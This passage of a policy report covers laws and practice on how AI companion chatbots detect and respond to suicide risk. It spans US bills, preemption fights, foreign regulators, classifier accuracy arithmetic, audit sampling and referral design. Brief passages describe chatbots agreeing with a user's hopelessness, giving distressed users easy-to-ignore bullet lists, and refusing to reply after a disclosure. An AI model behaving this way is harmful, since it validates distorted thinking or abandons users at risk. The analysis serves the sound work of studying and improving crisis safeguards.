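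Cruz also said companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from "facilitating suicidal ideation". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* instead used the phrase "materially assisting suicide". The second phrase would cover instructions for suicide, but perhaps not a chatbot that repeatedly agrees that the user's life is hopeless. Operators would need the bill's final wording to know what they must prevent.

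The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions. The committee approved it unanimously, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The original text, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), set fines of up to $100,000 per offense for making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide or self-injury. The committee replaced that text with a substitute. According to the office of Senator Blumenthal, a cosponsor, the approved offense covers chatbots that "solicit, induce, or coerce" minors to commit suicide or injure themselves.

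As in Connecticut, an operator's own test results could be used against it, here as evidence of recklessness. Neither senator's summary mentions a duty to detect risk or refer users to help. A teenager barred from companion apps might turn to a general assistant, where a referral duty would still matter.

The SAFE BOTs Act has advanced furthest, as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. According to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), the House passed the package by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, a threshold the package cleared by 11 votes. Key senators gave the package little chance in its current form.

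The KIDS Act's chatbot provisions would require an operator to offer minors resources for contacting a crisis hotline in response to prompts about suicide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The duty would apply when the operator knows or "should have known" that the user is a minor. The Congressional Research Service explained that a court would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. An operator could therefore have trouble claiming not to know that a user is a minor if she regularly discusses her eighth-grade homework.

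The campaign group Issue One opposed the package because it requires chatbot providers to maintain only "reasonable policies" on a narrow set of issues, instead of imposing a duty of care. A duty of care would let a regulator ask whether the operator designed its product carefully enough, while a policy duty makes it easier for the operator to cite its written policies as proof of compliance. The criticism is fair, but the hotline requirement is separate from those policies. A regulator could test it by messaging the chatbot about suicide from a minor's account.

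The SAFE KIDS Act would require documented crisis protocols, notices to parents and annual independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). It would not require providers to weaken encryption to read users' content, according to the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026). An operator that can't read stored conversations would need to detect risk while the chatbot is processing each message, and an auditor would have less to inspect afterward.

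### Attempts to override state AI laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a renewed attempt in Congress in November 2025.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The order does not repeal state laws, so operators must still follow the crisis duties in them.

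The order also asked Congress not to preempt state child safety laws, as MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported. This exemption applies to the legislation the White House would propose and does not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law.

An exception for child safety laws does not clearly protect the crisis duties toward adults in laws such as New York's and California's. If Congress overrode state AI laws and spared only those protecting children, an operator might still have to refer a 15-year-old to 988 but not a 40-year-old. A state could argue that its crisis law is a child safety law because children benefit from it too, but that argument is weaker if the statute does not mention age.

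In March 2026, the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) later described a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The bill might not override a state's requirement to display a helpline, because that requirement concerns how a company operates a chatbot, not how it develops the model. Development and operation are harder to separate when one company does both, especially if a state requires it to train the model to respond differently.

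Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the White House was also negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal measures that included children's online safety rules and age verification. States kept legislating in the meantime, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The KIDS Act would leave most state crisis laws in place. The Congressional Research Service described it as a federal floor that would displace only conflicting state laws and expressly preserve those giving minors greater protection. A conflict arises when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A state law requiring escalation after the hotline message would create neither problem. The bill would also preserve state contract, tort and product liability law, which matters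 to families who sue after a death. The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, had a similar conflict rule.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. But Broadband Breakfast reported that it would preserve protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI. The exception for minors would probably cover the audits in Adam's Law, and the one for deployers would probably cover Oregon's annual crisis reports. In November, Trahan proposed preserving any state law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves that proposal's prospects.

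### The Federal Trade Commission's information orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can investigate companion chatbots without a new law from Congress. On 11 September 2025, it sent orders for information to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand written answers for a study without first alleging that a company broke the law.

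The orders asked how the companies measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after release, and what they do to reduce them, particularly for children. Other questions covered how the companies:

- develop and approve characters;
- make money from users' engagement;
- inform users and parents about risks;
- enforce their own rules, including age limits;
- use and share personal information from conversations.

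The questions about testing cover more than a published protocol can show. A company might publish a page saying that it detects suicidal thoughts while its internal tests show that detection often fails in long conversations. Evidence from both before and after release could also show whether the company noticed the failure and what it did next.

The orders did not set a standard for crisis response, and studies based on such orders can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. The policy statement it proposed in July 2026 concerns AI accuracy, not crisis response. Under that statement, federal law would impliedly preempt a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt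 state law.

The bills in Congress would give the FTC a more direct role in crisis response. The agency could enforce the KIDS, CHAT and CHATBOT acts as consumer protection rules, and state attorneys general could also sue. Under the CHAT Act, the FTC would publish a yearly report on compliance, including compliance with the crisis provisions for companionship and therapy chatbots.

### China, Australia, Britain and the European Union

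Regulators elsewhere can also demand evidence before a user sues. China and Britain were both changing their rules in 2026, so an operator should check the text now in force before relying on China's December 2025 draft or Britain's February 2026 announcement.

China's draft rules contain the strongest intervention. The Cyberspace Administration of China published them on 27 December 2025, and they cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. If a user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers would collect these contact details when minors and elderly people register.

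The draft would also require providers to submit a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace authority when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other triggers. The assessment would cover how the provider identifies high-risk users, its emergency measures and how human takeover works. This would inform the regulator about how the protocol operates, although the provider would prepare the assessment itself.

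Australia's rules focus on the material chatbots give to children. Industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021, which began to cover companion chatbots in March 2026, require services to protect children from sexual content and material promoting suicide or self-harm. The eSafety Commissioner enforces the codes, with civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. An operator could satisfy a content restriction by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, but that might leave a distressed child without help.

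The commissioner can also require companies to explain how they meet the government's basic safety expectations. In October 2025, she sent notices under this power to Character Technologies and the companies behind Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. They had to answer questions about how they protect children from harms, including self-harm material, or face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot if its users can encounter content that other users have shared, including characters those users have made, or if it searches several websites. A private companion chatbot with neither feature could fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

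Covered services must address illegal content, including content that encourages or assists suicide. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from legal content that promotes suicide or self-harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends in its codes that large search services display crisis information when people search for suicide-related material.

Ofcom can demand documents, require a company to demonstrate how its systems work and appoint an expert to report on them. It can also obtain information for a coroner investigating a child's death. A company that breaks its duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

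The European Union's AI Act imposes no general duty to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service. It requires providers to make clear that users are talking to an AI system, and it bans systems that cause or are likely to cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social circumstances. A chatbot that exploited a lonely teenager's dependence to keep him talking could violate the ban if it met that harm threshold, but one that merely missed a suicidal message probably would not.

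National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The Commission can request a model's technical documentation and evaluate the model. Providers of the most powerful models must track and report serious incidents, so they could have to report a death linked to one of these models even if another company runs the companion app.

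### What these rules ask for that the American state laws do not

The clearest difference is that China's proposal calls for a person to take over the conversation. The crisis laws in New York, California and Oregon don't require a person to join, even when the danger is immediate. A trained person could ask questions, recognize sarcasm or role-play, and stay with the user until help arrives. But the operator would need staff at all hours, and a poorly trained moderator might be worse for the user than a quick connection to a crisis counselor.

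The largest services would have trouble staffing human takeover of conversations. If each of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week implied by OpenAI's 2025 estimate needed one 15-minute conversation with a person, the company would need 300,000 staff hours a week. It could reduce those hours by reserving takeover for the most urgent cases, but it would then depend on its classifier to identify them.

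China's draft would also require providers to assess their crisis response once their service reaches a certain size. Most American crisis duties include no such assessment, although Adam's Law will require risk assessments and independent audits for children's safety. In Britain, Ofcom can ask to see a covered system working, while New York's crisis law requires a protocol but does not provide for routine demonstrations to the attorney general. State investigators can use their general powers to demand evidence, but they usually need to open a case first.

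The European duty to report incidents also applies to developers of powerful models, while the American crisis laws mostly regulate the companies that offer the chatbots. If the same model failed to detect suicidal messages in ten companion apps, each operator might see only a few isolated failures. Reports from the developer could help a regulator connect the failures across apps.

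## Detecting suicide risk in conversations and measuring what is missed

An operator can count its referrals exactly, but the more important test of its protocol is how many people needed a referral and didn't get one. That number is harder to measure, and the operator can only estimate it.

### How operators detect risk

The simplest method is to flag any message that contains a phrase from a keyword list, such as "suicide" or "want to die". This costs almost nothing, and an auditor can read the whole list in a few minutes. But it would miss a user who writes that everyone would be better off without them, and it would flag a teenager who says she wants to die of embarrassment. Slang also changes faster than most companies update their lists. Many people write "unalive" instead of "kill", a habit that spread on social media as users tried to avoid moderation filters.

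A classifier trained on many examples can recognize suicidal wording that isn't on a keyword list, but if it scores each message separately, it lacks context. "I've made my decision and I feel calm about it" could be about leaving a job or about suicide, and the message that makes this clear may have been sent ten minutes earlier. In role-play, a single line rarely shows whether the character or the user wants to die.

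Scoring every message also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of harmless 50-message conversations. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true share would be lower, but an operator still can't present specificity measured on messages as specificity for whole conversations.

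A classifier that analyzes the whole conversation can combine signs that mean little separately, such as poor sleep, giving up a hobby and a sudden apology to the chatbot. But according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), most evaluations present the distress in a single message. An operator could therefore buy a classifier that scores well in evaluations but has never been tested on the kind of conversation its users have.

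Risk that builds over weeks is even harder to detect, because a classifier that looks at one conversation at a time starts over whenever the user opens a new chat. To catch a gradual decline, the operator has to keep some record between sessions, perhaps only a running risk score. New York's new restriction on using minors' mental health information from earlier sessions may limit this from January.

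The operator can also rely on the chatbot itself to detect risk. The model that writes the replies already has the context and can ask the user what they meant, but it may miss many crisis signals. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for people who care for relatives, four general models detected an average of 37% of explicit crisis signals and 14% of masked ones across 17 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 58% and 31%. Another language model assigned the provisional scores, and newer models have replaced all four tested models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The gap between explicit and masked signals is more informative, because every model detected a smaller share of the masked ones.

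A chatbot can also recognize risk that a separate safety classifier misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. One user had explained to Ash a private code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, which no keyword list could have contained, Ash's safety classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot recognized the meaning and gave crisis resources.

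Human reviewers can recognize irony and ask a colleague for a second opinion, but they are slow and expensive. In most protocols they see only what an automated system has already flagged, so they reduce false alarms but don't find the cases the system missed. Their judgment is also not an infallible standard. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance.

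Most careful operators will combine several methods. In Ash, a fast model flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model checks those messages to remove false alarms. This pair works separately from the chatbot, so a user fails to get crisis resources only if both the pair and the chatbot fail. If each missed 10% of cases and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss 1%. But their errors overlap, because both will miss a phrase in a language that neither handles well.

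An operator should measure sensitivity separately for each language its users write in, because overall sensitivity can be high even when the system misses many at-risk conversations in one language. If nine in ten at-risk conversations are in English, and the system catches 94% of those but only 54% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. Nelson and colleagues used only English messages. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) is a Chinese benchmark, but its material comes from public Telegram groups, where people write to one another rather than to a chatbot.

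### What "evidence-based" could mean

California's and Oregon's laws leave "evidence-based methods" undefined, but Colorado's attorney general has proposed a definition. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require a method that empirical research has validated and that scientists have tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. A reliable method gives similar results when measurements are repeated or made by different raters, and a valid method measures what it is supposed to measure.

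The August wording may not be final. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the department issued an interim draft on 6 October. Crenshaw wrote the comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that wanted further changes. Under both drafts, the rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

The August draft names four examples of evidence-based methods, all of which come from clinical practice.

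The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) separates suicidal ideation into five levels of increasing severity: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, some intention to act, and a specific plan with intent. It also covers past attempts and preparations. A short screening version has six questions, some of which the interviewer can skip depending on the answers. The scale's main strength for a crisis protocol is that it distinguishes a passing wish to be dead from imminent danger.

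Item 9 of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), a nine-item depression form, asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Answers range from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The item is quick to answer, but it combines passive thoughts of death with thoughts of self-harm and doesn't ask about a plan. A score of 3 therefore shows that the thoughts are frequent, but not necessarily that the person is in greater immediate danger.

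Researchers at the U.S. National Institute of Mental Health developed the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) for young patients in emergency departments. Its four yes-or-no questions cover whether the patient has recently wished to be dead, felt that their family would be better off without them, or thought about suicide, and whether they have ever attempted it. Anyone who answers yes to any of these gets a fifth question, about whether they are having thoughts of suicide right now. The message that everyone would be better off without the user closely resembles the second question, which gives an operator a clinical reason to treat it as a warning.

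In SAFE-T (Suicide Assessment Five-step Evaluation and Triage), a clinician identifies risk factors, identifies protective factors such as family support, asks about suicidal thoughts, plans and intent, decides on a level of risk and a response, and documents the decision. The framework organizes the clinician's judgment but doesn't produce a score with a cutoff. Its listing under a definition that requires tested sensitivity and specificity is odd, because those depend on who uses the framework and how.

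#### Why a valid questionnaire does not make a valid classifier

Decades of research on the C-SSRS have studied people who answered its questions. This research doesn't establish that a classifier can accurately sort messages into the scale's five levels, because the classifier has to infer the answers from whatever the user wrote. That inference can fail even if the scale is perfect. An operator might still cite the research to describe such a classifier as evidence-based.

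The clearest difference is that a nurse asks the patient about a suicide plan and can record a no, while a chatbot operator has no answer from a user who has never mentioned one. A classifier that treats the missing answer as a no will put people at too low a risk level, most often the guarded users whom a screening questionnaire is supposed to find.

A patient being screened for suicide risk in an emergency department knows why they are being asked and expects the answer to have consequences, whereas a chatbot user may be joking, playing a role, quoting a song or testing the chatbot. Questionnaires cover a fixed period, such as the past two weeks, but a user can move between last year's crisis and tonight without clearly marking the change.

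An operator could validate the classifier directly by asking consenting users to complete the C-SSRS and comparing their answers with the classifier's scores for their conversations over the same period. Some participants would report suicidal thoughts they had never mentioned to the chatbot. No classifier could find those in the text, so the operator should report them separately from cases where the classifier missed signs in the conversation. The study would need clinicians available for participants whose answers revealed immediate danger.

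A cheaper study has clinicians read the same transcripts as the classifier and assign C-SSRS levels, then compares the classifier's results with theirs. This is useful evidence, and much better than relying on an untested keyword list, but it doesn't show that an interview would have produced the same levels.

Alternatively, the chatbot could ask the screening questions when it detects a possible sign of risk. This is closer to how clinicians use the questions. The operator would still need a reliable way to detect those signs, and evidence that people answer a chatbot as honestly as they answer a nurse or a form.

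### What the accuracy studies measured

Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, report some of the best results for classifying single messages. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half about crises such as suicide, abuse or psychosis. Two clinicians labeled the messages and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then tested Verily's filter and two general content filters on these messages and on 794 human-written ones from a suicide and self-harm dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

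| Filter | Simulated messages: sensitivity | Simulated messages: specificity | Human-written messages: sensitivity | Human-written messages: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The simulated test was easy in two respects. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and only 8.6% contained slang or masked language. The harmless messages were about appointments, insurance, test results, diet and similar health matters, so a filter could distinguish them from "I want to kill myself" without being able to recognize a dark joke or a sad short story. Verily's filter wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless human-written messages, compared with less than 1% of the harmless simulated ones.

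OpenAI's 41.9% comes from a simulated set that included abuse, neglect and other crises that its moderation filter doesn't have categories for. The filter did much better on the dataset that concentrated on suicide and self-harm. An operator that uses a general filter should therefore look at its results on suicide and self-harm, not the overall figure.

The source of the labels matters as much as the score. On the NVIDIA dataset, the clinicians changed 55 of the 794 original labels, about 7%, before testing. An operator relying on the original labels would have counted some correct decisions as errors, and vice versa.

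Researchers also differ on what counts as a case. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which analyzes real chat logs, counts explicit statements of present or future suicidal intent, desire or plans, and excludes past intent and figurative speech. This rule suits that study, but it would probably exclude the message about being better off gone. A classifier could score 100% against such labels and still miss everyone who only hints at suicidal thoughts.

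*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a test with a more inclusive rule, under which a message counts as risky if any one annotator flagged it. This guards against experts overlooking a risk, but it also labels doubtful cases as risky. Of the 662 conversations in the test, 499 were unsafe. Researchers need many positive cases to measure sensitivity, but referral accuracy on a test set that is three-quarters unsafe is almost useless for predicting accuracy in an app where real risk is rare.

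In tests with simulated users, each user's risk level is known because the script sets it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used ten simulated users, each assigned a level of risk, from none to immediate, and a degree of openness about it. An operator could use the same design to measure how quickly its detection worsens as users become less direct. However, simulated users hint at their risk only in ways their designers thought of.

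Testing against these labels measures agreement with an expert, a script or another model, not what happened to people afterward. In the rest of this section, "real risk" means risk that qualified clinicians would confirm if they read the conversation.

### Rare cases and the choice of threshold

Suppose an app has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) involve a real risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated the same share for ChatGPT, but of weekly users rather than conversations. The app shows one referral in each conversation it flags.

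At the operator's current threshold, the system has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 at-risk conversations and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 998,500 harmless conversations, or 9,985. Only 12% of the resulting 11,335 referrals go to someone at real risk.

The operator now chooses a stricter threshold, with 40% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity. The system flags 600 at-risk conversations and about 499 harmless ones.

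| Result for 1,000,000 conversations | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations flagged | 1,350 | 600 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,985 | 499 |
| Total referrals | 11,335 | 1,099 |
| Referral accuracy | 12% | 55% |
| Missed cases | 150 | 900 |

Referral accuracy has more than quadrupled, but six times as many people at risk have received no referral. Colorado's August draft would have operators report referral accuracy, so an operator could improve its reported accuracy by making its protection worse. The draft also asks for information on failures to detect risk, and a regulator would need that information to see that protection had worsened.

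Overall accuracy, the share of all conversations classified correctly, is even more misleading. It rises from 99.0% to 99.9% under the stricter threshold, but a system that never flagged anyone would reach 99.85%.

Whether the original threshold is the right one depends on what the app does when it flags someone. At that threshold, the app reaches 750 more people at risk than at the stricter setting, but it also interrupts about 9,500 more who are fine, or roughly 13 for each additional person reached. If the interruption is a small card with a phone number, that seems worthwhile. If the app ends the conversation or alerts a parent, the extra mistakes could do real damage. An operator can use a low threshold for the card and a higher one for stronger steps, and should measure sensitivity at both.

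The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common risk is. Nelson and colleagues projected that if 2% of messages involved a crisis, 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct, based on its results for the simulated messages. At 0.15%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 16%. With the lower specificity from the human-written messages, the figure would fall to about 1%. That is probably too low for a general companion app, because the harmless messages in that dataset were unusually close to the subject of suicide.

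### Estimating missed cases from unflagged conversations

The operator in the example wouldn't know that it had missed 150 people. It knows that it made 11,335 referrals, and clinicians can review a sample of those to estimate how accurate they were. To learn about missed cases, someone has to review the 988,665 conversations the system did not flag.

Among those, about one in 6,600 (150 of 988,665) is a missed case. If reviewers read *n* conversations chosen at random, the chance that they find no missed case is approximately (1 − 150/988,665)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 19,700. Reviewers therefore need to read about 20,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case.

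An operator that reads 500 unflagged conversations and finds no missed cases has learned very little, because it would find none about 93% of the time even if there were 150 that month. The stricter threshold misses more cases, 900 in the month, so a sample of about 3,300 would be enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Finding one missed case also isn't enough to estimate how many were missed. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain three missed cases on average. If reviewers found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the whole month would be about 30 to 430 missed cases. Sensitivity could then be anywhere from 76% to 98%, which is too wide a range to tell a good system from a mediocre one. If each conversation took five minutes to read, the review would take one person nearly 1,700 hours.

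#### Sampling more where the risk score is higher

The operator can measure missed cases much better by using the classifier's scores to choose which unflagged conversations to review. Missed cases are usually more common just below the threshold than near zero, so reviewers should read a larger share of the higher-scoring conversations and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

If 20,000 unflagged conversations scored just under the threshold and included 120 of the 150 missed cases, reviewers who read 2,000 of those conversations at random would find about 12 cases. Because they read one in ten, they would multiply by ten and estimate about 120 missed cases in this group. A random sample of 2,000 from all the unflagged conversations would most likely contain none.

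The remaining 968,665 conversations contain the other 30 missed cases. If reviewers read 5,000 of these conversations, they will probably find none of them. By the statistical rule of three, when *n* observations include no events, the true rate is very likely below 3/*n*. Here that limit is 0.06%, or about 580 conversations. The operator therefore has a decent estimate of missed cases among the higher-scoring conversations, but only a loose upper limit for the rest.

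Dropping the low-scoring group for that reason would be a mistake. Messages that express suicide risk in a private code, an unfamiliar dialect or new slang may score near zero, and the operator doesn't know about these failures. If it samples only near the threshold and reports 120 missed cases as the total, it is assuming that the classifier missed none with low scores.

A second detection method with different weaknesses can help find cases that the first one misses. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 Ash conversations this way, half from September 2025 and half from December. They had a language model rate every conversation four times for suicide risk or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed conversations that the model had flagged but the safety classifier had not. For September, one flag out of four was enough to trigger a review. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists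 could keep up with, so for December the researchers required three.

The psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the safety classifier had missed. Both systems had flagged another 456 conversations. Even if all of those were real cases, the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among the conversations that the model flagged. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, and in one of them the user had agreed to contact another person but received no hotline number.

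The researchers reported these three failures as 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the language model had flagged. That percentage makes the result look better than it is, because the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations. Three of the 80 confirmed cases is 3.75%, but that figure makes the result look worse than it is, because it leaves out the people whom the classifier caught.

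Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing how either automated system had rated them, to check for cases that both had missed. They found real risk in six. The language model had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. But with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

By the rule of three, zero failures in 600 gives an upper limit of 0.5% of all conversations. Only 1% of conversations carried risk, so the sample can't rule out that nearly half of the people at risk received nothing. The larger audit makes such a bad result unlikely, but a regulator who saw only "below 0.5%" could easily mistake it for a sensitivity of 99.5%.

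Risk was also several times more common in the Ash sample than in the example above, as expected for a mental health product. At the example's rate, a random sample of 600 would probably contain one at-risk conversation or none. The operator of a general companion app would therefore learn much less from the same audit without a larger sample.

### What the sampling costs in privacy

Reviewers would have to read a random sample of 20,000 conversations to find about three missed cases. Companion chats contain sexual fantasies, family quarrels, medical worries and the secrets of friends who did not consent to the review. Almost all of the users in the sample were in no danger, so the review would not directly benefit them.

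Weighted sampling and a second automated system both reduce the intrusion. In the Ash audit, clinicians read fewer than 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations, including the disputed cases and the random sample, although the language model processed all 20,000. If an operator sends conversations to an outside company's model for this purpose, it discloses them to another business, even if no person there reads them.

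Slingshot AI used only conversations from people who had agreed to share data for research, and it removed identifying details. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledged that users who opt in may differ from the rest in distress, trust and how much they use the app. People who are ashamed of suicidal thoughts may be especially likely both to decline and to hint at those thoughts instead of speaking openly. The system's sensitivity could then be higher among volunteers than among everyone else.

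Once names are removed, a reviewer who finds that the system missed someone in serious danger last night may have no way to contact that person. An operator could let a small crisis team hold the key that links transcripts to accounts, with a written rule on when to use it. That would make the data less anonymous, and the operator would have to tell users so. The operator would also have to review conversations within hours or days, since a yearly audit would come too late to help.

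The Ash transcripts are not public, for good reason, so outsiders can check the researchers' arithmetic but not their labels. An operator could let an independent clinician relabel a small sample on the operator's premises, without taking copies. The operator should also limit how long it keeps the sampled conversations and record who opens them. Users who suspect that staff read their chats freely may stop confiding in the chatbot, and their distress would then be missing from both the flagged conversations and the sample.

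## Choosing what the chatbot does after detection, and whether referral helps

When a classifier flags a conversation, the operator can do anything from softening the chatbot's next reply to calling the police. A stronger step may reach someone who would ignore a crisis line's phone number, but it may also be taken when the user isn't at risk. At the lower threshold in the example app, only 12% of flagged conversations involved real risk.

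### What the chatbot says next

In the mildest response, the chatbot changes its tone by dropping the banter, acknowledging the pain and staying on the subject. The user keeps their privacy and can go on talking, which matters if they have told no one else. The risk is that a chatbot trained to please may move from sympathizing with the user to agreeing with their distorted thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, explain that a skilled clinician validates a patient's pain but also challenges such thoughts, for instance by offering to look at the evidence together when a patient feels like a burden.

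A kind reply can also fail by being too long. When the 29-year-old woman whose case NPR reported told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help and the 988 number. Her mother believes the advice was easy for her to ignore because so much of it was in bullet points. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot responded to the woman's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. ChatGPT never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist. The conversations took place before February 2025, and OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's responses since then.

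The chatbot can also ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide and whether they are safe right now. Members of the public learn to do this in a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which Saltz and Leibowicz compare to CPR. One person they consulted suggested that chatbots could play the same role, asking questions and directing people to care without acting as an emergency service.

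In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,342 students at six New York high schools to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had answered those questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Some operators may fear that asking about suicide will put the idea in a user's head. A school survey differs from a conversation with a chatbot, but this result makes it harder to defend not asking as the cautious choice.

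In role-play, a direct question also helps establish whether the user is speaking for herself or for her character. A user of the fantasy app might write that her character wants to die. If a helpline card replaces the knight, she may conclude that she said too much and drove him away. If he asks about it in character, she may take the question as part of the plot. The app could instead pause the story, ask in plain words whether she means herself, and keep talking with her whatever she answers. If she was only writing a sad scene, the question interrupts it for only a few seconds.

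Some operators block the chatbot's reply. According to CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services*, its companion app scans every message for self-harm content and either refuses to generate a response or replaces it with a safer one. It also displays a crisis notification. A replacement can still be supportive, but a refusal leaves the user without an answer just after a disclosure. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation at such a moment may itself harm users by effectively abandoning them. A California bill that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) considered in April proposed a forced pause after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours. A pause could interrupt a harmful exchange, but it could also teach users not to express a crisis a second time. A chatbot can instead refuse to give dangerous information while continuing the conversation.

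### Showing a number or connecting a counselor

A banner with a crisis number lets the user decide whether to call and alerts no one else. It does little harm if the user was flagged by mistake, and a regulator can easily check that it appears, but it is also easy to dismiss. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan, which is a written list, prepared with help, of a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

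The operator also has to decide how long the banner stays. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that users can dismiss the banner and that it won't appear again for about two hours. This spares a novelist from constant interruptions, but if she dismisses it while working on a chapter and writes within those two hours that she wants to die herself, no second banner will appear. Claude may still give her crisis resources in its reply, but her protection then depends on the model alone. Google made the opposite choice for Gemini. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced an interface that lets users call, text or chat with a hotline at one touch and keeps that option visible for the rest of the conversation.

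In what clinicians call a warm handoff, one provider connects the patient directly to the next. One-touch access to a helpline doesn't do this. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. In a chatbot, a warm handoff might mean that a counselor joins the same window and already knows why the user needs help. At present, a user who has just managed to describe their distress usually has to do so again to a stranger, because operators don't share the chat. Anthropic, for example, sends nothing from Claude to the helplines. This protects confidentiality, but an operator could let the user edit and send a short summary.

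Some users prefer talking to the AI and won't want a handoff, a problem that Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists as unsolved. Those who do call may have to wait. If a tenth of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate contacted a helpline, that would be more than six million contacts a year. Google has promised hotlines $30 million over three years, which would be about $1.60 per contact.

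### Telling someone else

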